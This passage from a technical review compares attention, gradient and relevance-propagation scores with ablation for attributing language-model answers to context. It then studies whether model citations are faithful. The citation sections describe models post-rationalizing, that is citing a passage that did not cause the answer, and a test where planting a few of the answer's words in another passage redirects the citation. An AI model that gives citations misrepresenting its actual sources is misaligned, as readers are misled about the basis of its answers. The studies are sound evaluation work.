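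Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe how this happens inside a single head. Let two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and values of 1, and let a third have a weight of almost zero and a value of 0. If either of the first two disappears, its weight moves to the other and the output stays at 1. Only removing both brings it down to 0. Writing *g*ⱼ for how fast the model's output changes with weight *s*ⱼ, the gradient with respect to a token's score is

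∂(output) / ∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σ *s*ₖ (*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

When the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, their *g* values are equal and the differences cancel. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient is then nearly zero, even though the tokens together determine the output.

This is the same situation as the two copies of the council notice, and the gradient misses the duplicates just as leave-one-out effects do. Edin and colleagues compare it to a firing squad, where stopping either of two soldiers would not have saved the prisoner. Their remedy recomputes the attention weights during the backward pass as if they were more evenly spread, so that the differences no longer cancel. They chose it by testing which method best approximated the effect of removing sources together, so an attributor that uses it should match leave-one-out effects less well where sources are redundant.

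Edin and colleagues also correct for layer normalization, which rescales each position's representation to a standard size. When a component is removed, the rescaling amplifies the others, which hides some of the removal's effect. To keep this from affecting the gradient, they hold the scaling factor constant in the backward pass.

### Gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients

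In practice, most gradient scores use the derivative with respect to the token embeddings instead of a fade-out weight, and there are three common ways to reduce that derivative to a single number.

The gradient norm is the size of the derivative, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute by summing the absolute values of its entries over all the tokens in a source. It measures sensitivity to a tiny change to the embedding in any direction. It can't be negative, so a passage that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that supported it.

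Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the derivative by the corresponding entry of the embedding and adds up the products. The sum, which can be positive or negative, is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding were set to zero. Masking or deleting a token can have a different effect from zeroing its embedding, so even a perfect estimate could differ from the ablation effects that researchers compare it with.

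Integrated gradients average the derivative along a path from a baseline *x*′, such as all zeros, to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Integrated gradients avoids much of the saturation problem because its path passes through inputs where the output is still changing. It takes many backward passes, and Pramanik and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the baseline and the path. The path also brings in all the sources together, whereas leave-one-out removes one source and keeps the others.

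A product of three numbers shows the difference. Take *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that *f* = 24.

| Score | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set the input to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient norm | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Gradient times input is exact here because the function is linear in each input separately. Integrated gradients divide the 24 among the inputs, and gradient norm ranks the smallest input first. But gradient times input can also overestimate the effect of removing an input. Edin and colleagues give the case of a number that enters a product twice, as a token's representation does when the head computes both a query and a key from it. If the query is 4*x*, the key is 5*x* and *x* is 3, the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting *x* to zero lowers the score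 by 180, but gradient times input gives 360. Their correction divides the gradient by two at such products.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also makes one backward pass through the model, but it passes back shares of the output score instead of derivatives. At each layer, it divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same, so the tokens' final scores add up to the output score.

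Dividing relevance in proportion is straightforward for a sum but not for a product. Attention contains two products, query times key and weight times value, with a softmax between them that turns scores into weights. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, gives half the relevance of a product to each factor. You et al. show that the result depends on the order of multiplication. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, computing (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 in both.

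They confirmed this with two small networks that classify handwritten digits, identical except for the order of multiplication and without a softmax. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out effects. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks but correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method that doesn't depend on the order of multiplication can still disagree with leave-one-out. The same test can't be run on a real transformer because of its softmax.

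The softmax needs a rule of its own. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which gives the attention scores the relevance

R(*a*ⱼ) = *a*ⱼ × (R(*s*ⱼ) − *s*ⱼ Σ R(*s*ₖ))

You et al. see two problems with passing relevance through the softmax. If all the scores are equal, the softmax still produces even, nonzero weights, and LRP spreads relevance over inputs that may have no effect. If the scores are large but similar, the weights look flat and the linear approximation misses the large effect that removing one input can have. The rule also cancels for redundant tokens, because when all the values are equal, each weight's relevance is proportional to the weight itself and the bracketed term in the rule is zero.

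To test the softmax rule, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version that treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Treating the weights as constants in only the last six of the twelve layers gave 0.55, and in only the first six 0.29, so on these sentences the error came mostly from the later layers. On the longer reviews of IMDB, the correlation was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. You and colleagues suggest this is because longer texts contain more correlated words, but they did not test this.

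The SST result is good evidence that the softmax rule causes a large part of the disagreement on short texts. But it comes from BERT, which reads text in both directions and was used here to classify reviews as positive or negative, so it may not carry over to models that write answers from long prompts. Methods that agreed better with leave-one-out also didn't always do better when many tokens were removed in order of their scores. On SST, for example, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on that test.

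### Estimating the terms that the gradient leaves out

Liaw and colleagues keep the gradient and estimate the higher-order terms of the Taylor series. This is difficult because there are so many of them. With *n* sources there are *n*² second derivatives and *n*³ third derivatives, although leave-one-out needs only the *n* of each order that involve a single source.

Their algorithm, which they call sketching, picks a random direction *g*, a list of *n* random numbers, and computes how the whole gradient changes along it. For the second derivatives, entry *i* of the result is

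φ″ᵢᵢ *g*ᵢ + Σ φ″ᵢⱼ *g*ⱼ (over all *j* other than *i*)

Multiplying this by *g*ᵢ and averaging over many random directions leaves φ″ᵢᵢ, because the products *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ with *j* ≠ *i* average to zero. Each direction gives an estimate for all *n* sources at once. The same computation also gives the higher terms, but *g* must then have complex entries. The algorithm then discards the most extreme estimates for each source, averages the rest, and directly ablates the few sources whose estimates look least reliable.

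The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the overall size of all the degree-*r* coefficients together, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires that for every B > 0 and every *r* ≥ 1

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) must not grow with the number of sources if the guarantee is to be useful. The theorem uses B = 4, so the coefficients have to shrink at least as fast as 1/4ʳ. The interactions between sources count too, even though no leave-one-out effect contains them, because they are the noise in the estimates.

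If stability holds, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out effects to within ε α(4), with probability 1 − δ, using a number of model evaluations of order

min{*n*, (√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε}

The second expression doesn't contain *n*, so for a fixed accuracy a longer prompt doesn't need more evaluations, though each one takes longer. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run, since it includes a backward pass and the higher derivatives. The constants in the proof are large. With ε and δ both at 0.01, they give about 114,000 evaluations, and the algorithm would ablate every source in any prompt with fewer sources than that. Constants in proofs are often much larger than needed in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee fewer evaluations than ablating every source in an ordinary prompt.

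Liaw and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order min{*n*, √log(1/ε) / ε} on the number of evaluations needed to estimate all the leave-one-out values with a constant probability of failure. They consider functions of the form *w*ᵀA*w*, whose leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of the matrix A. Each evaluation reveals the product of A with at most two chosen vectors. The bound covers methods that use only values, gradients and derivatives of gradients along a direction, so a method that also uses the model's internals might do better.

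The stability assumption is harder to accept when one passage dominates. In the single-head example, the degree-*r* term for a passage is proportional to *s*ʳ, so a passage with more than a quarter of the head's weight violates the condition at B = 4. This may not carry over to a full model, which has many heads and also attends to the question and instructions, but it suggests that the assumption is least safe for a passage the answer depends on.

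The experiment with the twelve news items doesn't test that case. Liaw and colleagues identified item 7, which held the answer, by its large gradient and measured its effect directly. They then kept it in the prompt and applied the sketch to the other eleven items. In 128 trials with eight random directions each, the estimated size of the coefficients fell from degree one to degree four, as stability requires. The estimates also varied less than those from an older sketching method with the same number of directions. The experiment used one prompt with one answer, and they call it a proof of concept.

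## How closely do attention and gradient scores match ablation?

Theory explains when attention and gradients should mispredict an ablation, but experiments are needed to show how often they do. The first experiments date from 2019 and tested networks far smaller than current language models. Tests on language models began in 2024. These tests use different sources (sentences, paragraphs or single tokens) and different measures of agreement, so their numbers are rarely directly comparable. The studies can still be compared on whether attention or gradients come closer to ablation, and on whether a method that does well on one model also does well on others.

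### The 2019 dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then combined the words' representations into one prediction. Each source was a single word.

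For each text, they removed one word at a time and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Changes in either direction counted, so a word that worked against the prediction could score as high as one that supported it. They also computed a gradient score for each word, equivalent to the absolute value of gradient times input, with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 means that two scores order 65 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance.

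| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and leave-one-out (recurrent) | Attention and gradient (recurrent) | Attention and gradient (feed-forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
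| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

In the recurrent models, the average correlation between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across all the datasets and the classes that the models could predict. Gradients correlated with leave-one-out more strongly than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average.

The last column comes from a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. With that encoder, agreement between attention and leave-one-out also rose, by about 0.375 on average. This is probably because a BiLSTM's representation of one word contains information about its neighbors, so the attention weight on that word can reflect their content too. Transformers have the same problem, which attention rollout is meant to correct for.

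Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights and left the text alone. In one example, a model gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, with high attention on "was", that gave the same 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little too. This is good evidence against reading an attention heat map as *the* explanation of a prediction, but weaker evidence about how well attention matches ablation, because moving weights among representations that share information differs from removing a word from the input.

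Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights inside trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to matter more in some respects, but in many cases a gradient-based ranking of the weights predicted the effects of altering them better than their size did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. The same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected Jain and Wallace's conclusion that attention is not explanation, without claiming the opposite.

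The dispute concerned small classifiers with one attention layer and a few possible outputs, and Jain and Wallace limited their warning to recurrent models. A language model has hundreds of attention heads or more, and its response can be many sentences long, so the 2019 correlations are a poor guide to how well its attention weights predict ablation results.

### Sentences and paragraphs as sources

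Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on language models, with sentences as sources. Their main comparison used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question from a whole Wikipedia article, which has 166 sentences on average. Contexts average 42 sentences in Hotpot QA, and the news articles in CNN DailyMail average 32. They attributed each sentence of a response separately, measured the top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops and the LDS, and averaged the results.

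The attributors that needed little compute were average attention, the gradient norm and semantic similarity. Semantic similarity uses a separate small model to compare a numerical summary of each source with one of the response sentence, so it doesn't depend on the language model. The comparison also included leave-one-out scores and the linear model fitted to between 32 and 256 random ablations per response.

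On Llama-3-8B, average attention came close to the ablation-fitted scores, but on Phi-3-mini it did poorly with the same datasets and procedure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that attention is not consistently reliable. LDS tends to favor attributors with only positive scores, such as attention, so the choice of metric can't explain the poor result on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried more elaborate attention and gradient scores (attention rollout, gradient times input and another version of the gradient norm), but all were less effective than the versions in the main comparison. In further tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, the scores fitted to 32 ablations again beat the baselines.

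Leave-one-out was one of those baselines, and 32 random ablations matched or beat it overall, even on articles where leave-one-out needs well over a hundred runs. Leave-one-out is guaranteed to win only on the top-1 drop, so an attribution method that reproduced its effects perfectly would not necessarily lead this benchmark.

Liu and colleagues used exact leave-one-out effects as the reference, computing them for two much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They scored each attributor by how high it ranked the sources with unusually large effects, using mean average precision. The sources were sentences in SQuAD 2.0 (50 per example) and HotpotQA (41 per example), and paragraphs in QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers (38 per example). Each dataset supplied about 1,000 examples. The attributors that needed little compute were total attention, the gradient norm and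 sentence similarity.

With Llama 3.1 70B, some version of AttriBoT was at least as accurate as each of these and used no more computation, on all three datasets. With Qwen 2.5 72B, attention was the exception. Its mean average precision was about 10 points higher than with Llama, and AttriBoT no longer clearly dominated it. Liu and colleagues call attention's performance with Qwen surprising and don't explain it.

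Each of the two benchmarks suits the method its developers propose. ContextCite fits a linear model to random ablations, and LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random ablations. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out effects, and Liu and colleagues score every method against those effects. Either benchmark's ranking of ContextCite against AttriBoT is therefore somewhat suspect. The attention results are less affected, since both groups used attention only as a baseline and both found that its quality varies by model.

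### Ablating less, or ablating a smaller model

AttriBoT also needs little computation, but it still removes text. Its simplest speed-up, reusing earlier computation, made it about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

A larger saving comes from removing whole paragraphs first. A HotpotQA prompt has about ten paragraphs of four sentences. Instead of removing all 41 sentences in turn, the procedure removes each paragraph once, keeps the two with the largest effects, and then removes the eight or so remaining sentences one at a time from a much shorter prompt. If *n* is the number of sentences, *H* the number per paragraph and β the share of paragraphs kept, then

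speed-up = *H*(*n* − 1) / ((β²*H* + 1)*n* − β*H* − *H*)

For HotpotQA with β = 0.2 this gives about 3.9, before any reuse of computation. The saving approaches *H* in very long contexts, so it is largest when paragraphs are long. The first pass may discard a paragraph that contains an important sentence. This should be rare on HotpotQA, because the effect of removing a paragraph closely tracked the summed effects of removing its sentences.

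The third saving replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family, called a proxy. The large model still writes the response, and the proxy computes how much less likely that response becomes without each source. On HotpotQA, the effects computed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those computed with the 70-billion-parameter version. A 1-billion-parameter proxy still reached 0.88, with roughly a seventieth of the compute per run. When Liu and colleagues used the 8-billion proxy only to pick ten sentences for the large model to check, those ten included 85 percent of the sentences with unusually large effects. Proxies from another family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama, worked somewhat less well.

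With all three speedups combined, attribution can run 30 times faster than generating the response, whereas exact leave-one-out takes about ten times as long as generation. Attention and gradient scores therefore have to compete with fast ablation as well as slow ablation. A user who can run a small model from the same family has little reason to accept an attention or gradient score that hasn't been checked, especially on a model like Phi-3-mini.

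### Single tokens as sources

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives full figures for several attention and gradient scores side by side. The paper proposes LTP, a method similar to relevance propagation that carries the direction of the answer token back through the network to the input in one backward pass. It compares LTP with the older scores by masking single tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several other models.

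Their masking sets a token's embedding to zero. The disruption test zeros the *K* highest-scored tokens, and the recovery test zeros everything except those tokens. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the correct next token's probability as *K* grows. A good attributor has a low disruption score and a high recovery score, and the total score is recovery minus disruption.

The three datasets involve different tasks. In Known 1000, the model completes a factual statement from memory, so there is no passage and the sources are words in the statement. In SQuAD v2.0, it answers a question from a paragraph, and the answers are at most two words long. In IMDb, it judges whether a short film review is positive or negative. Each cell below gives the total for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

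| Attributor | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 / 7.5 | 1.8 / 1.3 | 1.5 / −1.2 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 / 19.1 | 72.4 / 27.9 | 11.5 / 31.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 / 22.3 | 60.1 / 23.1 | 11.9 / 1.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 / 0.7 | 28.9 / 4.7 | 7.1 / −27.8 |
| Gradient | 10.8 / 6.6 | −3.3 / −1.4 | 0.1 / 8.7 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 / 9.0 | 29.2 / 2.4 | 1.7 / −18.5 |
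| Integrated gradients | 14.6 / 13.7 | 61.6 / 16.2 | 11.1 / 15.9 |
| LTP | 28.1 / 28.8 | 74.8 / 32.4 | 30.2 / 26.3 |

SQuAD is the closest of the three datasets to the bridge question. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1, mean attention came within three points of LTP, and it was slightly better on the disruption test alone (17.1 for attention, 17.7 for LTP). The plain gradient scored below random on SQuAD for both models. Gradient times input got less than half of attention's total, even though it is a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing an embedding, which is the operation this test uses. Integrated gradients did better than both simpler gradient scores on all three datasets for both models, as one would expect if saturation distorts the simpler scores.

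With Llama-3.1, every older method scored far below LTP on the film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues argue that the evidence in a review is spread over many words, and that attention misses it because it only tracks where information moves. Their own Llama-2 results weaken this argument, since mean attention scored 31.9 on the same task and beat LTP's 26.3, although last-layer attention scored only 1.1. They describe the results on other models as reproducing the same ordering, but the Llama-2 results on film reviews do not.

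The test covers only short answers and the probability of a single next token. Zeroing embeddings also produces inputs unlike any normal prompt, as Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge, so deleting the tokens instead might change the totals. The same group developed the winning method and reports a single run. The baseline results are still useful, because nothing in the set-up obviously favors attention over gradients.

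### Integrated gradients against single removals

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with ablation directly in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, but they removed changes inside the model rather than text. They wanted to find out where a user's suggestion takes effect in Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Their prompts describe a moral dispute and ask whether the author is in the wrong, and some add that the user thinks so.

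For each model they trained a small module that edits the internal representation of every token about halfway through the network. The edits make the model's next-token probabilities on a prompt without the suggestion resemble those on a prompt with it, or the reverse. They used integrated gradients to divide the improvement in this match among the edits. They then set one edit to zero, left the others in place and measured how much of the improvement disappeared.

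For each response, Im and colleagues took the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and ablation effects of these ten edits.

| Score | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The figures are medians over responses. Ranking the edits by size alone gives much of the correlation with ablation, especially on DeepSeek, so the gradients contribute less than the first row suggests. RelP, a form of relevance propagation, evaluates its derivative at the point where the module makes no edits. It therefore estimates the effect of adding one edit to the unmodified model, whereas the ablation removes one from the fully edited model. This difference may explain some of RelP's low correlation.

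The set-up is unusually favorable to integrated gradients. With ordinary text, the result depends on an arbitrary baseline such as all-zero embeddings. Here the baseline is the unedited model, which matches the ablation because ablating an edit sets it to zero. The selection of edits also raises the correlation, since half of them have the highest scores in the response. When Im and colleagues included every token's edit, in ten examples per model, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most tokens have low scores and that noise determines their order.

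### Why agreement drops when every source counts

Jantsch and colleagues found the same effect when they scored attention heads instead of tokens. On 200 sentences where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to supply the right person's name, they compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and measures the change. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all heads and 0.905 among the heads with a real causal effect.

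The lower figure means little because about 900 of the heads had a negligible effect. An attributor that ranked the other 124 perfectly and those 900 at random would still get a correlation of only about 0.32 over all heads.

Long contexts make this worse, because most passages don't matter. Suppose an attributor ranked the two influential sentences in ContextCite's Antarctica example first, in the right order, and the other 96 at random. Its rank correlation with the leave-one-out effects would average 0.06, although it found both sentences a user would want to see. Its average precision would be 1.00 if those two were the only outliers. A low rank correlation over all sources is therefore weak evidence against an attributor unless the correlation among the influential sources is also low.

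This weakens the 2019 result but doesn't overturn it. Jain and Wallace ranked every word of every text, including many that hardly mattered. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other over the same words than attention did with either, so noise among unimportant words can't explain all of attention's weaker agreement.

### Which findings carry over

In the 2019 experiments on recurrent classifiers, gradients predicted the effect of removing words better than attention did. In the 2026 experiments on the two Llama models above, mean attention beat every gradient score on all three tasks. One plausible reason for the reversal is depth. Jain and Wallace's gradient passed through one attention layer with its weights fixed, while a language model's gradient passes through dozens of layers. Jantsch and colleagues cite earlier work showing that raw gradients in deep networks suffer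 from saturation and a kind of noise called shattering. None of the studies here varied depth alone to test this explanation.

Attention rollout did worse than a plain average of the attention weights in both studies that tried it, although it is better justified. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this with sentences and Jantsch and colleagues with tokens, which makes it one of the firmer results in this literature.

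Attention's quality also varied between models in all three comparisons on language models: between Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and between two generations of Llama on film reviews. None of the studies explains why, but the models may differ in how many of their heads copy information from the context.

The effect of source size is less clear, because none of these studies compares attention or gradients at several source sizes with the same model and data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried single words as sources on DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over paragraphs, and even their ablation-fitted scores had a lower LDS than with sentences, though they tested sentences on other datasets. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words interact more strongly than sentences do.

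Someone who wants to use attention as an attributor on a new model can't rely on published results for a different one, but checking it takes some computation only once. With 32 random ablations on each of 100 prompts (3,200 runs), chance would move the average LDS of an uninformative attributor by only about 0.02. The attention scores shuffled among the sources are a suitable baseline.

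## Do a model's citations name the passages that changed its answer?

A citation takes even less computation to obtain than an attention score, because the model writes it as part of the answer. Citations are also the only evidence most readers see of what shaped an answer. Unlike attention scores, citations don't rank the sources. If a model given passages A, B and C writes "The bridge opened in 1934" and cites A, it has only separated A from B and C. As with a top-k drop, ablation can test this grouping by removing every cited passage and measuring how much less likely the sentence becomes. Most evaluations of citations check only whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

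### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. If the model could give the date of the bridge without passage A, and removing A would lower the probability of the answer only from 0.90 to 0.88, then citing A is correct but hardly faithful.

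Faithfulness in this sense is narrower than contributive attribution. If the model misreads the council notice and writes "1943", a contributive method should identify the notice, but citing it is neither correct nor faithful under this definition. The definition is also yes-or-no, while ablation effects come in degrees, and Wallat and colleagues don't set a threshold. They suggest testing for conditions that any faithful citation should meet, such as not changing when irrelevant documents are added, as long as the answer stays the same.

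Wallat and colleagues worry mainly about post-rationalization, where a model answers without regard to the documents and then looks for one that agrees with its answer. The order of writing can't reveal this, because models usually write the citation after the statement whether or not the cited document affected it. Wallat and colleagues also consider citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them in a separate step afterwards. This seems too strong, since ContextCite also works on finished answers and bases its scores on the measured effects of removing text.

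Automatic support checks can't reliably tell whether a model took a claim from the passages or from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested four entailment models, which are classifiers that judge whether one text follows from another, on both kinds of claim. They measured how often a classifier rated a claim from memory as less supported than a claim from the passages. The average over 24 measurements was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

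Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, but their experiment replaced the date throughout the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, while 96.5 percent of the cited claims from the passages did. A check that compared the dates would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result shows that these classifiers overlook a changed number. The explanation would hold for unedited passages, where even a perfect support check couldn't tell the groups apart.

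### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each. They appended a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization, because the passage contained the words but not the facts around them.

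The original phrase could be found in the new answer in 63 to 70 percent of cases. Among those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added this control and repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, planting four consecutive words from the answer. Its results for Natural Questions are below.

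| Passage that receives the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| From a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |

The first two rows count a citation only if it is attached to the sentence that supplied the words, while the last row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. The last row's raw rate of 84 percent is an artifact, because the experimenters chose passages the model had already cited, so the rate without planting is necessarily 100 percent. With the stricter count, planting raised the rate for these passages by 10.6 to 19.7 points, but only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a precise estimate. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the original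 phrase, so the artifact may not affect their 55 percent, but they ran no control.

For passages the model had retrieved but not cited, the rates on the other datasets were 14.8 percent on HAGRID, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. HAGRID and QAMPARI also draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses web pages. These rates are far below the 57 percent for Command R+, but the models, retrieval and planted phrases all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the model alone.

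In one example, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that featured the Joker. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

This is strong evidence that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but weaker evidence that the new citation is unfaithful. The altered summary has Ledger's name next to text about the Joker, and the model may have used that summary when writing the second answer. The first answer shows only that the model didn't need the planted words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Removing the Ledger article and the altered summary one at a time,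 and measuring the fall in the answer's log-probability, would give more direct evidence, though the model could still get the answer from whichever one remained.

### One example where citations and removals disagree

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes documents one at a time and compares the results with the model's citations. It uses HotpotQA, whose annotators marked the documents needed to answer each question. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct received ten documents and was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the annotators had marked.

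In the removal tests, however, one of the two cited documents had a strong influence and the other a weak one. Seven of the eight uncited documents also counted as influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have strengthened the pattern of answering "American". They call the mismatch the citation-influence gap.

This is one example. They also ran the system on all 7,405 validation questions, but without the removals, because those would have required eleven runs per question. How often the mismatch occurs is therefore unknown.

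The influence measure is also a proxy. Their software didn't provide token probabilities, so they had the model write a new answer after each removal and compared the two texts:

influence = 0.8 × (1 − word overlap) + 0.2 × (1 − citation overlap)

Each overlap is the number of items that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. The average influence across the ten documents was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so no document can have scored below about 0.65, and the new answers can have shared at most about 4 percent of their words with the original on average. Nearly every removal seems to have completely changed the wording, including removal of the cited document with "weak" influence.

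That document counted as weak because the cutoff was the higher of the median score for this question and a fixed minimum. With a median cutoff, at least half of the documents always count as influential, however small their effects. The labels therefore reflect the order of the scores and give little information about how much any document mattered.

Faizan and Alharthi prove that, if the model is nearly certain of each token and always picks the most probable one, any change in wording means that the token probabilities changed substantially where the two answers first differ. But this applies equally to a change from "Both men" to "The two directors" and a change from "yes" to "no". The leave-one-out effect avoids part of this problem by keeping the response fixed. The example shows that citations can match the annotated documents perfectly without matching the removal results. The finding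 that seven uncited documents were influential is much less certain.

### Which parts of the model produce a citation

Another approach is to test whether the computation inside the model that produces the citation depends on the one that produces the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching. Each prompt contained one short document, one factual question, and an instruction to cite the document only if the model had used it. If the question asked for the capital of Uganda, the relevant document might be "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other version of the prompt, the document was an unrelated sentence with the same structure.

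After the answer, the model either opens a bracket to begin a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured the difference *D* between the model's raw scores for these two tokens and computed

patching score = (*D* after patching − *D* unrelated) / (*D* relevant − *D* unrelated)

A component scores 1 if copying its output alone from the relevant run into the unrelated run restores the citation, and 0 if copying it has no effect.

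In the first layer, a feed-forward block changes the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and that information then reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both versions of the prompt, yet patching that position alone could restore or break the citation. Many components in layers 10 to 20 also contribute. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the citation behavior, but no single head restored more than about 30 percent. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must be met before the model cites. Later layers raise the score of the opening bracket.

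Scaling these components changed how often the model cited. Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citation by 1.2 recovered more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Reducing a set of necessary components to 0.6 of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, where the model has to cite several documents, scaling the same components raised the share of examples with exactly the right citations only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

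Van Dort and Heuss's most important claim for faithfulness is that the model's representation at the answer token was not among the most decisive influences on the citation. They had expected this representation to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. They conclude that the model may decide to cite by matching names between the question and the document, in parallel with producing the answer. This would fit the planted-word results.

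The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. Documents that named Uganda also gave its capital, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of matching names from the effect of containing the answer. A document that named Uganda without giving the capital, such as "Uganda lies in East Africa", would have separated them. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so, as they acknowledge, they can't say how much the two processes overlap. And because the prompt contained only one document, they could study whether the model cites, but not why it cites one document rather than another, which a user with ten documents also needs to know.

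### Rewarding citations with ablation

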